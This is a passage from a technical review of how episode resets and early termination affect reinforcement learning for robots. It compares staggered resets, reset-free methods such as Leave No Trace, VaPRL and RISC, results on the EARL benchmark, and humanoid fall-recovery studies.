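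In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) fixed this by running groups of simulators forward by different amounts before training. In the example, four groups would start at steps 0, 25, 50 and 75, so every update includes all parts of the task. Episode length and starting states stay the same.

Over ten runs per task, staggering resets made learning faster and more reliable on several manipulation tasks. It made no difference to a walking humanoid, probably because the robots fall at different times, which soon staggers their resets anyway. On cube stacking, ordinary training stopped getting faster beyond about 1,000 simulators, whereas staggered training kept getting faster up to more than 6,000.

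The advantage of staggered training depends on how often the policy is updated. On cube stacking, with an update every 4 steps, staggered training reached a final reward of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for ordinary training. With an update every 8 steps, the rewards were 0.74 and 0.62. At 16 steps the two methods were level, and at 32 ordinary training was slightly ahead. But frequent updates are useful, because training with updates every 8 to 16 steps took a third to a half as long as training with long intervals.

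Some problems that seem to be caused by resets are therefore caused by doing all the resets at once. But staggering the resets does not help an agent find states it would never otherwise reach, because every new episode still begins in the usual way.

### Reducing future reward without stopping the simulator

Early termination works badly when there are many rules to break. A four-legged robot, for example, should keep its knees off the ground, its motors within their limits and its movements smooth. An untrained robot breaks at least one of these rules almost all the time, so if each violation ends the reward, it receives almost no reward to learn from.

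Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", made the ending partial. Each violation produces a number δ between 0 and 1, which grows with the size of the violation, and the learning algorithm multiplies the present reward and everything after it by 1 − δ. The update target becomes

(1 − δ) × (r + γv(s′)).

At δ = 0 this is the ordinary target, and at δ = 1 it is zero, much like a termination. The simulator keeps running in either case, and the researchers stress that these terminations are not resets.

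Values of δ between 0 and 1 give the robot a reason to recover after breaking a rule. For example, the endless walker's state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. If the robot breaks a rule for a single step with δ = 0.25, that step is worth 0.75 × 100 = 75. If it keeps breaking the rule forever, the value is only about 3. The robot can therefore learn to stop breaking the rule at once. With δ = 1, both would be worth zero, so the robot couldn't learn that stopping is better.

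Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 constraints. They set δ to its maximum of 1 only for the most serious violations, such as hitting the ground with a knee. For the rest, they raised the upper limit on δ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which left the robot free to explore at first. Averaged over four training runs in simulation, this method scored 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated method scored 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When every violation cut off all future reward, the robot scored zero.

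The policies also worked on a real robot, the small four-legged Solo-12. One version succeeded in 79.4% of attempts across stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Another version, which expressed the task itself as a constraint, succeeded in 90.6% but broke the torque limit more often.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to algorithms that reuse old data. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, its method produced its most natural walk after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for an existing method. The two walks were about equally natural, matching human measurements for 62.9% and 64.6% of the gait cycle, respectively. According to the paper, the method only discourages violations and can't guarantee that none will occur.

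Other teams have relaxed early termination more directly, partly so that robots can learn to recover. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) lets a recovering humanoid stray from its reference movement for up to three seconds before the episode ends. *Stubborn* (2026) replaces the fixed termination rule with a probability of ending the episode.

All these methods make training less dependent on stopping at every mistake, but they still use episodes. Solo-12's training episodes, for example, lasted only ten seconds.

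### When deployment supplies its own resets

Critics object that resets and early termination only postpone the problem, because a robot will eventually have to work where no simulator can reset it. How serious this problem is depends on the robot's job.

Even some advocates of training without resets accept that many tasks are episodic. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) observe that robots often repeat the same task, so a deployed policy may well start from familiar states even if resets were hard to arrange during training. Sharma and colleagues' benchmark for autonomous learning therefore has two settings: a deployment setting, which scores only the finished policy, and a continuing setting, which counts all the reward an agent earns over its lifetime.

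A robot on a production line can still be reset after training. A conveyor belt brings a new part every few seconds, and the robot can return its arm to a fixed position in between. If training covered the positions in which parts arrive, the robot's reliance on resets does little harm. The same is true of a program that plays a game with a definite end.

A production line usually resets the task after a success and not after a failure. If a part jams in the machine, the next one still arrives on time. A policy whose training episodes always ended at a jam has not been trained to clear one, so the factory needs a worker or another program to do it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often jams happen and how much each one costs.

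In some jobs, such as managing inventory, recommending content and investing money, Wan and colleagues note that the designer can't return the world to an earlier state. In others, the agent can get a reset, but doing so has a downside. For example, a cleaning robot caught in cables can ask someone to put it back on its charging dock.

Training with resets can also prepare a robot for some failures, if some episodes start in states that resemble those failures. Yin and colleagues used their simulated policies to train others that work from camera images, then tested those on a real arm. The arm inserted a peg in 85% of trials but in only 22% at the first attempt, so about three-quarters of its successes came after it had dropped the peg and picked it up again, without anyone resetting the scene. Many of its training episodes had begun with a peg lying on the table, which looks much like a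 dropped peg.

Success was lower on the other tasks, at 56% for the table leg and 15% for the drawer. A policy trained to imitate 100 human demonstrations managed about 2% on each task, but the comparison is weak because the camera policies had learned from 80,000 simulated demonstrations. The arm also can't retry after every failure. It trained only with the object placed on the table, in the air above it or near the goal, so someone still has to pick up a peg that rolls onto the floor.

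## The view that agents should train without resets

Researchers who want agents to train without resets think that effortless resets in simulators have misled their field. Most algorithms depend on thousands of resets, and on a real robot each one takes human labour or special equipment. If a peg rolls onto the floor, for example, training stops until somebody picks it up.

Reset equipment can be elaborate even for a simple task. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project in which a robot hand learned to rotate balls. To deal with dropped balls, the researchers put a funnel under the hand and scripted a second robot arm to pick them up.

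Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Leave no Trace* that the bottleneck in many real tasks is the time a robot spends waiting for a person to reset the environment, because it collects no data while it waits.

### What goes wrong when resets become rare

Sharma and colleagues built their 2021 benchmark, EARL, to measure how well agents learn with very few resets. They model an occasional reset as a small probability ε at every step. After action a in state s, the chance of arriving in state s′ is

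(1 − ε) × p(s′ | s, a) + ε × ρ(s′),

where p describes how the environment normally behaves and ρ is the starting-state distribution. A reset therefore comes every 1/ε steps on average. Ordinary episodes correspond to an ε between 0.001 and 0.01. The researchers think a person could reasonably step in every few hours to few days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, which puts ε between 0.000001 and 0.00001.

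EARL has a measure of success for each of its two settings, deployment and continuing. For the deployment measure, the researchers regularly test the agent's current policy from ordinary starting states, and the agent doesn't learn from these tests. Its score is the total shortfall

Σₜ [J(best policy) − J(πₜ)],

where πₜ is its policy after t steps of training and J is the return from an ordinary start. A low total means that the agent learned a good policy quickly. The continuing measure is the agent's average reward per step, including all the time it spends practising.

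The two measures can favour opposite behaviour. A robot that closes a door and leaves it shut collects reward at every step, which is ideal for the continuing measure. To do well on the deployment measure, it has to keep reopening the door to practise closing it, even though opening it brings no reward.

Before testing any special methods, Sharma and colleagues trained the standard SAC algorithm on a simulated running cheetah and a simulated swimming fish, and increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. Performance fell sharply on both. The cheetah result was surprising because the cheetah runs on an endless plane and can keep practising without a reset.

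The researchers blamed bootstrapping. Each value estimate depends on the next one, and without episode endings the chain of estimates becomes so long that learning becomes unstable. They broke the chain by giving every 1,000th step a target of r instead of r + γv(s′), as if the episode had ended there. Pardo and colleagues had warned that this was a mistake, but it effectively solved the problem for the cheetah, where the small bias did much less harm than unstable estimates.

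The same change didn't stop the fish from getting worse as resets became rarer. The fish has to reach a goal, and once there it has to leave before it can practise reaching it again. It had needed resets to move it away from the goal, whereas the cheetah had needed episode endings only to stabilise its estimates.

Eysenbach and colleagues had found this problem in 2017, in a simulated game of catching a ball in a cup. An agent that trained only on the task, without resets, caught the ball and then kept it in the cup, because that earned the maximum reward. Every test began with the ball hanging below the cup, and the agent never learned to catch it from there.

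### Learning to put things back

Their method, Leave No Trace, trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy earns the reward for the task, and the reset policy earns a reward for getting back to something like the starting state. For a walking robot, that means standing upright near where it began. Each round works as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The agent looks up the reset policy's value estimate for that action. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this is roughly the probability of getting back afterwards.
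3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over immediately. This is an early abort. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.
4. When the forward policy's time is up, the reset policy takes over anyway.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the agent asks for a hard reset, which on a real robot a person would have to provide.

In one simulated task, the agent pushed a puck that could slide out of reach. The method used half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward, though it learned somewhat more slowly. In another task, where a simulated cheetah ran along a cliff, the method used about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward, probably because the agent spent less time stuck at the bottom.

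The method depends on an accurate estimate of what the agent can undo, and the estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar states. The researchers therefore trained 20 estimates and aborted if any fell below the threshold. With a single estimate, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets. Raising N from 1 to 4 cut hard resets on that task by a further factor of 2.5, but also lowered the reward by up to a quarter, since the agent stayed longer in hopeless positions.

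In Leave No Trace, the agent always tries to return to the ordinary starting state. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, thought this was too narrow. They trained a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object to a target without resets. During training, the object was usually close to the target and the reward was high. When they tested the policy from other positions, it made very large errors, because the agent had spent nearly all its training time with the object at the target.

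A good training score can be misleading when there are no resets. Zhu and colleagues point out that a reset also provides information about the task, because it puts the agent in the states from which it will later have to succeed.

Their system, R3L, lets the agent create its own variety. It runs the task policy for a fixed number of steps, then a perturbation policy for the same number. The perturbation policy is rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states. R3L measures a state's unfamiliarity by how badly one neural network predicts the output of another, fixed network, because these predictions improve for states the agent has often seen.

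Zhu and colleagues also tried this on a real robot hand, which had a camera as its only sensor and a reward based on pictures of the finished task. They left it to practise unattended. After 17 hours of turning a valve and 5 hours of sliding beads along a rod, it succeeded from nearly all the starting positions they tried. Without the perturbation policy, it failed from most of them. This is good evidence that a real robot can learn without anyone resetting it, although the valve couldn't roll away and the beads couldn't leave their rod. They tested the harder task with a loose object only in simulation.

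Seeking new states has a disadvantage too, because the agent may keep attempting the task from places where it has no chance yet. VaPRL, from another 2021 paper by Sharma and colleagues, chooses the starting points more carefully. It trains a single policy that can aim for any goal, including a place from which to start. Before each attempt at a goal g, the agent picks a starting state:

C(g) = the state closest to the ordinary start, among those where V(s, g) is above a threshold.

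Here V(s, g) estimates how well the agent can reach g from s. At first, only states next to the goal qualify, so the agent practises the last part of the task. As it improves, states further back qualify too, until it is practising from the ordinary start. OmniReset's robots also learned to succeed from near the goal first, but the simulator placed them there, whereas a VaPRL agent has to get there by itself.

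In simulation, VaPRL needed 500 times fewer resets than ordinary training to learn to close a door, and 1,000 times fewer for two other tasks. It used fewer than 20 resets in all. It did as well as ordinary training on the door and better at moving a mug around a table, although it spent about half its practice undoing the task. Every method compared began with a few demonstrations, some of which showed how to undo the task.

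VaPRL's advantage on the mug task seems to come partly from its choice of starting states. When the researchers had the simulator place the agent directly in the states VaPRL had chosen, the agent learned better than it did from the ordinary start. This result is consistent with the argument for well-chosen resets as well as the argument for training without resets.

### Results on the EARL benchmark

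Sharma and colleagues then compared these methods on EARL's six simulated tasks, with five runs each. The robots had to move a mug, close a door, insert a peg, operate kitchen appliances, pick up a light bulb and walk to places in a pen. The table shows the final policies' average returns from ordinary starting states. A perfect score is 1 on the first three tasks. The other three have their own scales, where higher is better.

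| Task | Standard algorithm | Forward and reset policies | R3L | VaPRL | Ordinary resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Peg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen | −2,705 | −2,733 | −2,639 | not run | 1,204 |
| Light bulb | −239 | −242 | 729 | not run | 2,029 |
| Pen | −1,041 | −986 | −186 | not run | −42 |

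The special methods clearly helped with the mug and the door, but none came close to ordinary training on peg insertion or in the kitchen. The paper's text also says that R3L beat ordinary training in the pen, but its table shows the opposite. VaPRL ran only on the tasks with demonstrations.

Maps of the states that the agents visited suggest that they struggled because they no longer had regular resets to keep them near the states that mattered. The mug-moving gripper drifted into the corners of the table, the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to go into, and the walking robot wandered far from its goals. When agents did learn without resets, their policies worked better from unfamiliar starting positions.

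The methods ranked differently on the continuing measure. On the mug task, the standard algorithm earned the most reward over its lifetime, 0.012 per step against 0.009 for VaPRL, but its final policy was by far the worst. Presumably it often left the mug at a goal and collected the reward. On the door task, VaPRL was best over its lifetime as well, with 0.574 per step against 0.373 for the standard algorithm, so practising for deployment can also increase reward during training.

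### Better switching and world models

Peg insertion can be learned without frequent resets. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) introduced RISC, a method that matched or beat ordinary training on both the peg and door tasks. Like Leave No Trace, RISC alternates between doing the task and undoing it, but it changes direction early when the agent is confident of reaching its current goal, because more practice in a familiar place would teach the agent little.

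RISC measures confidence as

F = γᵏ,

where k is the number of steps the policy needs to reach the goal. With γ = 0.99, F is 0.90 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.37 for one 100 steps away. If the agent turned round with probability F at every step, it would do so far too often, since even an F of 0.1 would mean a turn after about ten steps. The probability of switching is therefore

F × (1 − βⁿ),

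where n is the number of steps since the last switch and β was 0.9 on the peg task. There is also a minimum number of steps between early switches.

RISC's other change is to treat a switch between policies as a truncation and bootstrap value estimates from the state the agent has reached. When the agent stops inserting a peg and starts pulling it out, for example, the insertion task has not ended. If RISC treated the switch as a termination, the forward policy's value estimates would depend on when and where the agent switched, which keeps changing as both policies learn.

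Removing this correction caused a significant drop in performance across the benchmark, while removing early switching caused a modest one. Some of the apparent difficulty of learning without resets therefore came from the old time-limit mistake, made at the switch between two policies instead of at the end of an episode.

This result is consistent with the cheetah experiment, where a false ending helped, because the cheetah had only one false ending per 1,000 steps and reset-free agents can switch much more often. With a false ending every 200 steps, the endless walker's value would fall from 100 to about 67.

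Yang and colleagues gave the agent a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. The agent can then practise in imagined runs starting from any state it remembers, which gives it a kind of reset without resetting the real environment.

MoReFree builds on an existing method that seeks out states where its world model predicts badly. Without resets, the earlier method explored everything, including large areas irrelevant to the task. MoReFree spends 20% of its rounds going to one of the task's goals and then back to a starting state, with some exploration after each trip. In the remaining rounds, it explores as the earlier method does. It also takes 20% of the goals for its imagined practice from the task's goals and starting states.

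Both world-model methods did better than earlier reset-free methods on seven of eight simulated tasks, even though they had no demonstrations or reward from the environment. On the three hardest tasks, MoReFree beat the simpler version by 45%, 13% and 36%. It learned to retrieve blocks from corners and beside walls, where they would otherwise have stayed for a long time. Both methods did poorly at closing a door, perhaps because predicting the door's movement is harder than learning the task.

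### Pretrained models and real robots

All these methods train fairly small networks from scratch. Many robots now start instead with a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and has already been trained on recorded demonstrations. Such a model might need fewer resets, because it starts with roughly the right behavior.

In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that two of these models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, still depended heavily on resets during further training. Their simulated benchmark has 16 tasks, such as putting one object on another, in four scenes. Tasks in the same scene follow one another, so an object badly placed in one task is still there for the next unless the scene is reset. Both models reached a success rate of 65% when the scene was reset before every task. OpenVLA reached 37% and SpatialVLA 25%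 with a reset every four tasks, and they reached 0% and 2% with a reset every 32 tasks.

One cause was the arm's starting position. Demonstrations usually begin with the arm in a fixed pose, but without resets it starts each task wherever the last one ended. Returning the arm to that pose between tasks needs no human help. Doing so raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every four tasks and by 10 points with a reset every 32.

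The objects also drifted across the table and eventually fell off or ended up out of reach, after which the robot could no longer earn any reward. Wu and colleagues therefore added a rule that reset the scene whenever this happened. With scheduled resets every 32 tasks, the rule raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%, almost as high as with a reset before every task. Resetting every four tasks early in training and every 32 later raised it only to 40%.

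Learned resets did not help. A model also trained to put objects back in reachable places did no better than one trained with scheduled resets alone, and a model that also had to move objects onto other receptacles, similar to R3L, failed to learn any task. Putting an object back is about as hard as the original task, and the robot can get stuck while practising that too. Resetting stuck scenes worked best even when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets.

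These are the most troubling recent results for the idea that an agent should learn to reset itself, though they come from one benchmark, and the comparison of reset methods used only one model. They support a weaker version of the view, in which a robot returns its own arm to the starting position and a person steps in only when the scene is beyond the robot's control. Policies trained with rarer resets also did better with unfamiliar arrangements of objects, which suggests that rarer resets do more than save labour.

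The problem with the arm's position also appeared on real hardware. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small robot arm and gave it one policy for placing a cube in a tray and another for taking it out, so that each task reset the other. The placing policy worked the first time when run by itself. In the loop, it failed all five times until the researchers made the arm return to its home position between attempts. Neither policy was learning during these tests, so the results show only what the loop needs to run.

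Tasks that reset each other have supported much longer periods of real learning. Telrandhe and Sharma cite a 2021 project in which a robot hand used this method to train for more than 60 hours without human resets. But the designer has to find a suitable set of tasks, and many jobs have no useful opposite task.

Other recent systems use AI models to do some of the designer's work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write programs that reset a real robot's task. One program, for a task of inserting a graphics card into a computer, locates the motherboard and the slot, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. It checks for failure and retries if needed. The task is still reset, but nobody has to write the script by hand. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a vision-language model runs the practice loop and, according to Telrandhe and Sharma, favours tasks the robot has recently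 done badly.

### States that nobody can undo

Even clever switching between controllers cannot undo irreversible damage, such as a broken glass. VaPRL's formal setting assumes that the agent can always return to earlier states, and Patil and colleagues warn that RISC may be poorly suited to irreversible environments because it explores so aggressively. In Yang and colleagues' harder block tasks, walls kept the blocks on the table.

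Walls are a sensible engineering solution, and Sharma and colleagues recommend them for VaPRL, but they are also training scaffolding. An agent that has always trained inside them has had no reason to learn to keep a block away from the edge.

Leave No Trace deals with irreversible states, but Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. That may be acceptable for a puck that slides out of reach, but not for a car at high speed. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has lost a block or broken a wine glass.

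EARL's formal framework allows for such differences by giving the agent a limited budget for help. Each request reduces the budget by an amount that can depend on the state and the kind of help, and training ends when the budget runs out. The agent then has a reason to avoid trouble and to ask for help only when the help is worth what it takes from the budget. This resembles penalizing resets in a continuing task, and someone again has to choose the size of the penalty.

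### What unattended practice costs

Counting only human resets leaves out the time and joint movement that unattended practice takes. Telrandhe and Sharma recorded both for each attempt, along with any human help. In their first ten-minute session, the robot arm succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts and needed help once. Failed attempts took 242 of the 434 seconds in which a policy was running. At the end of the session, the arm kept hovering just above the cube without grasping it, and the program would have kept trying indefinitely.

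Whether to try again or call a person depends on the chance of success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, a failure takes 48 seconds, and the outcomes are independent. The expected time lost to failures before the next success is then

48 × (1 − p)/p seconds.

With p = 0.6, this is 32 seconds, so it is rarely worth interrupting anyone. With p = 0.05, it is 912 seconds, or about 15 minutes, and calling for help starts to look worthwhile.

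In a later test, the placing policy succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts, close to the first case. Failures didn't come in runs either, since the attempt after a failed placement succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the usual rate. As the calculation would suggest, a rule that called for help after two failures in a row saved no robot time, and it needed twice as much help per success as a rule that kept trying. The test had only five sessions, and much of the extra human time was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

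Robot time is often much cheaper than human time, particularly at night, which favors reset-free training. But this argument for fewer resets depends on what each costs locally. For a fragile robot or a slow task, having a person put an object back in a few seconds may be cheaper than having the robot practice undoing its work for hours.

### Resets that remain, and the case for a single lifetime

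"Reset-free" training usually still includes some resets. In EARL's main comparison, the environment reset every 100,000 to 400,000 steps for the reset-free methods and every 200 to 1,000 steps for ordinary agents, so the reset-free methods had 100 to 1,000 times fewer resets, depending on the task. Wan and colleagues found large gains from resetting about once every 10,000 steps, but those resets were much more frequent than EARL's, so it is unclear how much EARL's remaining resets help. EARL's deployment measure also starts every test from a reset, so it doesn't show whether a policy could keep working for days.

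In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) also want to remove these resets. They list ten properties that an agent should have to keep learning throughout its life. The first is that it learns continuously in one uninterrupted lifetime, with no labels showing where one task ends and another begins, and no resets that restore an earlier state or erase what it has done.

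Proponents of this view care about what a reset does for the agent. They accept dividing the record of a run into any number of episodes, provided that the agent doesn't see the divisions and nothing in the world changes. By this standard, even a scripted return to a home position might count as a reset, because it restores part of an earlier state.

The main argument against resets is that they cut the link between an action and its later effects. A reset can refill a supply that the agent has used up, repair damage or move the agent out of a bad position. If the agent can't tell that a reset has happened, an exhausted supply seems to reappear for no reason, and a stable world looks inconsistent. An agent with a single lifetime can also combine an early observation with something it finds much later.

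Meinert and colleagues accept that training without resets makes learning harder. Episodes let an agent revisit similar situations many times and can signal when to store what it has learned. Without them, experience is one long stream, and new learning can overwrite old skills.

Few existing methods meet the requirement set by Meinert and colleagues. They credit Leave No Trace with greatly reducing human help, but object that it still divides the agent's life into repeated attempts and returns. They are more positive about LiSP, a 2020 method that uses a learned model to avoid states from which the agent could not recover. In tests with simulated hoppers and four-legged robots, LiSP kept running without resets while the target speed changed, but it started with recorded data and a known reward function. Another method, PT-DQN, met the whole requirement in a small control experiment, but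 Meinert and colleagues know of no published test in which one agent showed all ten properties.

The case for training in a single lifetime is strongest when an agent's actions have lasting effects and it must adapt while doing its work. The case is much weaker for a robot that repeats one short task, because banning resets entirely would make training harder with little obvious benefit. Meinert and colleagues describe their properties as desirable rather than necessary, and they accept that researchers may study individual abilities under easier conditions.

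They also point out that researchers often reset an agent in a less visible way, by running its whole life several times to tune its settings. This gives the agent information that it could not have if it had only one life. Patil and colleagues, for example, started every trial run in a fresh world as they searched over three values of β, four minimum times before a switch and four proportions of attempts that could end early. The team then chose different combinations for different tasks.

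## Do robot policies trained with resets fail when the resets are gone?

A simulated hopper trained in episodes of a few hundred steps later hopped for a million steps without a break. It needed resets during training because it could not stand up after a fall, but once trained, it could run without them for as long as it stayed upright. An algorithm can therefore need resets to learn a policy that works without them.

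Most experiments only test whether an algorithm can learn without resets. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents learned jobs such as hunting deer and making salad in a simulated world. Some agents returned to a starting state after each completed task or every 200 steps, and others were never reset during training. In salad-making, the agents trained with resets solved 12% of the test tasks, while the others solved none and often got stuck in corners of the map or in areas with no resources. But every test task was an episode with a fresh start, so the comparison doesn't show how either kind of agent would have performed if left running.

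*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) reports a similar failure to learn. Its simulator put a four-legged robot back at the start only when the robot reached its target. Robots trained with PPO tended to get into positions they could not escape, and their return stayed near zero.

EARL's main results do score finished policies, but only from the usual starting states, so a policy that depends on resets loses nothing.

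### Finished policies in unfamiliar states

Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test on one EARL task, in which a gripper moves a mug to one of four places on a table. They started three trained policies from states spread evenly over the whole range, instead of the usual starting states. The policy trained with ordinary resets, one every 200 steps, lost 37.4% of its performance. The other two had trained with a reset every 200,000 steps. The one that had alternated between doing the task and undoing it lost 14.3%, and the VaPRL policy lost 2%.

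If these losses are fractions of the usual scores, the ordinary policy fell from 0.80 to about 0.50, the alternating one from 0.94 to 0.81, and VaPRL from 0.98 to 0.96. The differences are large, but they come from one simulated task, one of the few that the methods with rare resets had learned well. The ordinary policy also scored lowest from the usual starts, so it may just have learned the task less thoroughly.

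A bigger problem with using this result against resets is that the mug experiment can't separate the effect of resets from the effect of always resetting to the same narrow set of states. The ordinary agent began every training episode in such a set, and the experiment had no agent that was frequently reset to states all over the table. That agent might have done as well as VaPRL. Simulated walkers that trained from varied poses coped much better with unfamiliar ones, even though they were reset frequently throughout training. Each test trial also began with a reset, so the experiment measured how well the policies handled unfamiliar starting points, not how long they could keep working.

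Wu and colleagues tested OpenVLA and SpatialVLA in conditions closer to real use, having them carry out four tasks in a row without resetting the scene. The robot had 80 steps for each task, and if it failed, it moved on to the next one with the objects wherever it had left them. They compared versions of each model trained with a reset before every task to versions trained with a reset every four tasks.

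On the first task, the two kinds of training gave comparable results. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 26% of the time after training with a reset before every task and 40% after training with rarer resets. For SpatialVLA, the figures were 18% and 33%. On the fourth task, training with rarer resets nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. The pattern was similar for sequences of tasks that were not used in training.

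The sequences began with objects touching or close together. In tests of single tasks from similar layouts, all four versions succeeded between 55% and 64% of the time. So every version did worse when it had to start from the scene its last attempt left behind, but the drop was much larger for the versions trained with a fresh scene for each attempt. That larger drop is the best evidence so far that trained policies can depend on resets.

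This evidence is still limited. The test covered simple pick-and-place tasks in simulation and lasted four tasks, the same interval between resets that the better models had trained with. It also doesn't rule out the alternative explanation for the mug experiment, because training with rarer resets exposed the models to more scattered objects, and a designer could also provide that exposure by scattering the objects at every reset.

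### Falling down

Falls are the clearest example of how a policy can come to depend on resets. If every fall ends the episode, the policy gets no training in what to do on the floor, so the robot would get up only by luck.

A short test can easily miss this. Suppose a robot falls with probability q at each step and can't get up. The chance that it is still standing after t steps is

(1 − q)ᵗ.

One Humanoid policy in Wan and colleagues' experiments fell 1.4 times per 10,000 steps, so q is about 0.00014. If falls are equally likely at every step, the policy would complete 87% of 1,000-step episodes without falling, but only 25% of 10,000-step runs and about one in a thousand 50,000-step runs. It would therefore look reliable in ordinary benchmarks but would almost certainly fall during a long job.

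If the robot can get up from a fraction p of its falls, the average number of steps before a fall that it can't recover from is

1/(q(1 − p)).

This is about 7,000 steps with p = 0 and about 143,000 with p = 0.95. Learning to get up can therefore increase a robot's endurance more than falling much less often.

### Getting up again

Reinforcement learning on real legged robots goes back more than two decades, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Early projects tuned a few settings of hand-designed controllers on the robot itself. Deep networks need far more trial and error, so researchers usually train them in simulators, where standing a fallen robot up again takes no effort. Sharma and colleagues mention one exception, a 2020 project on learning to walk in the real world that used extra tasks as approximate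 resets.

Engineers often used a separate program to get a fallen robot back up. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), which trains one get-up policy on seven simulated humanoid bodies, describes the traditional approach as scripting a sequence of key poses for each robot. These scripts take a lot of work to tune and often fail when the robot lands in an unexpected position. Such a script is in effect a built-in reset. Eysenbach and colleagues had noted that episodic training on real robots generally relies on either hard-coded routines or people to return the robot to the start. A walking policy that has never learned to get up can therefore work unattended if a second program handles its falls.

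More recent methods learn recovery from many different fallen positions, a change that *UniReLo* (2026) also describes. To make this possible, designers have to change the rules for ending an episode. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) calls the usual rules "unsuitable" when the robot is supposed to fall and recover. In that project, an episode ended early only if the joints or body moved too fast, not if the robot hit the ground.

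In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree H1-2 humanoid robot to keep its balance and to stand up after a fall. Training episodes began with the robot standing, squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back. Once the robot was upright, the simulator pushed it hard enough to knock it over, so it practised balancing, falling and getting up again. With the finished policy, the robot stood up in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials, taking about five seconds on average. Most failures happened when the robot got stuck in an awkward position and ran out of time.

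The policy succeeded in all 10 trials on the real robot, which started out lying, sitting, kneeling or crouching. In three trials, the robot's joints began to shake after it stood up, and the researchers intervened as a precaution.

In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to walk, run, get up after a fall and then resume the commanded motion. In simulation, they knocked the robot over with a strong push while it was moving. It got up and returned to nearly the commanded speed in 97% of 1,250 trials, with no resets, early termination or outside help during a trial.

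They then kicked the real robot, which is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 64.5 kilograms. Of the 47 kicks while it stood still, five failed to knock it down, eight triggered a hardware protection system, and 34 led to a fall with the policy still running. The robot got up from all 34 falls. Another 21 kicks while it walked or ran caused four falls and one protective stop. After each fall, the robot got up and continued moving as commanded.

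These results are impressive, but they come from few trials. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and 34 out of 34 with a rate as low as 92%. The protective stops also matter, at least for a robot that has to work alone, because someone presumably has to restart it. If they count as failures, the robot dealt with 34 of the 42 kicks that it did not simply withstand, or 81%.

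### Why practice on the floor is not enough

Both humanoid projects found that letting episodes continue after a fall is not enough to teach a robot to get up. Fu and colleagues trained one version without the reward for imitating recorded movements, under otherwise matched settings. It followed speed commands more accurately than any other version but failed all 1,250 get-up tests. Poddar and colleagues trained a version without their balance measures and staged training programme, and it never rose from the ground. Its reward still increased with height, but it did not find the sequence of movements needed to rise.

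Fu and colleagues greatly sped up training by applying an upward force of up to 400 newtons to the robot's head whenever the robot was not upright. They gradually withdrew the force once the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time, and it was gone after about 1,900 training iterations. A robot trained without the force took about 16,900 iterations to reach 80% success. The force was itself training scaffolding, but the finished policy did not depend on it because the designers removed it before training ended.

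Both robots learned to recover in training that used resets. Fu and colleagues started half of their simulated robots in poses from recordings of getting up, which ranged from lying down to nearly upright. Poddar and colleagues ended an episode early if the robot's centre of mass had not risen for two seconds. This avoids spending hours of simulation on useless struggling, which is also why ending episodes at a fall helped DeepMimic's characters.

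For falls, more resets seem to fix the dependence on resets, provided that they put the robot in the situations it needs to handle. This supports keeping resets, though critics can reply that a designer has to anticipate those situations. Falling over is an obvious one, but a robot that works for months in a house will get into trouble in ways that nobody listed.

### A simulator that had never seen a fall

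A robot policy can also lack experience of falling because it trained in a learned simulator whose own training data lacked falls. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands. It takes its own predictions as input to generate imagined movement, which a policy can train on. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published system of this kind for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot.

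Singh rebuilt the simulator and trained copies of it on the recording its developers had released. The recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated walking, divided into ten episodes. The robot does not fall in any of them. Singh then trained policies inside three of these learned simulators and tested them in a conventional physics simulator, where they fell in all 80 test episodes. In the learned simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes had ended in a fall.

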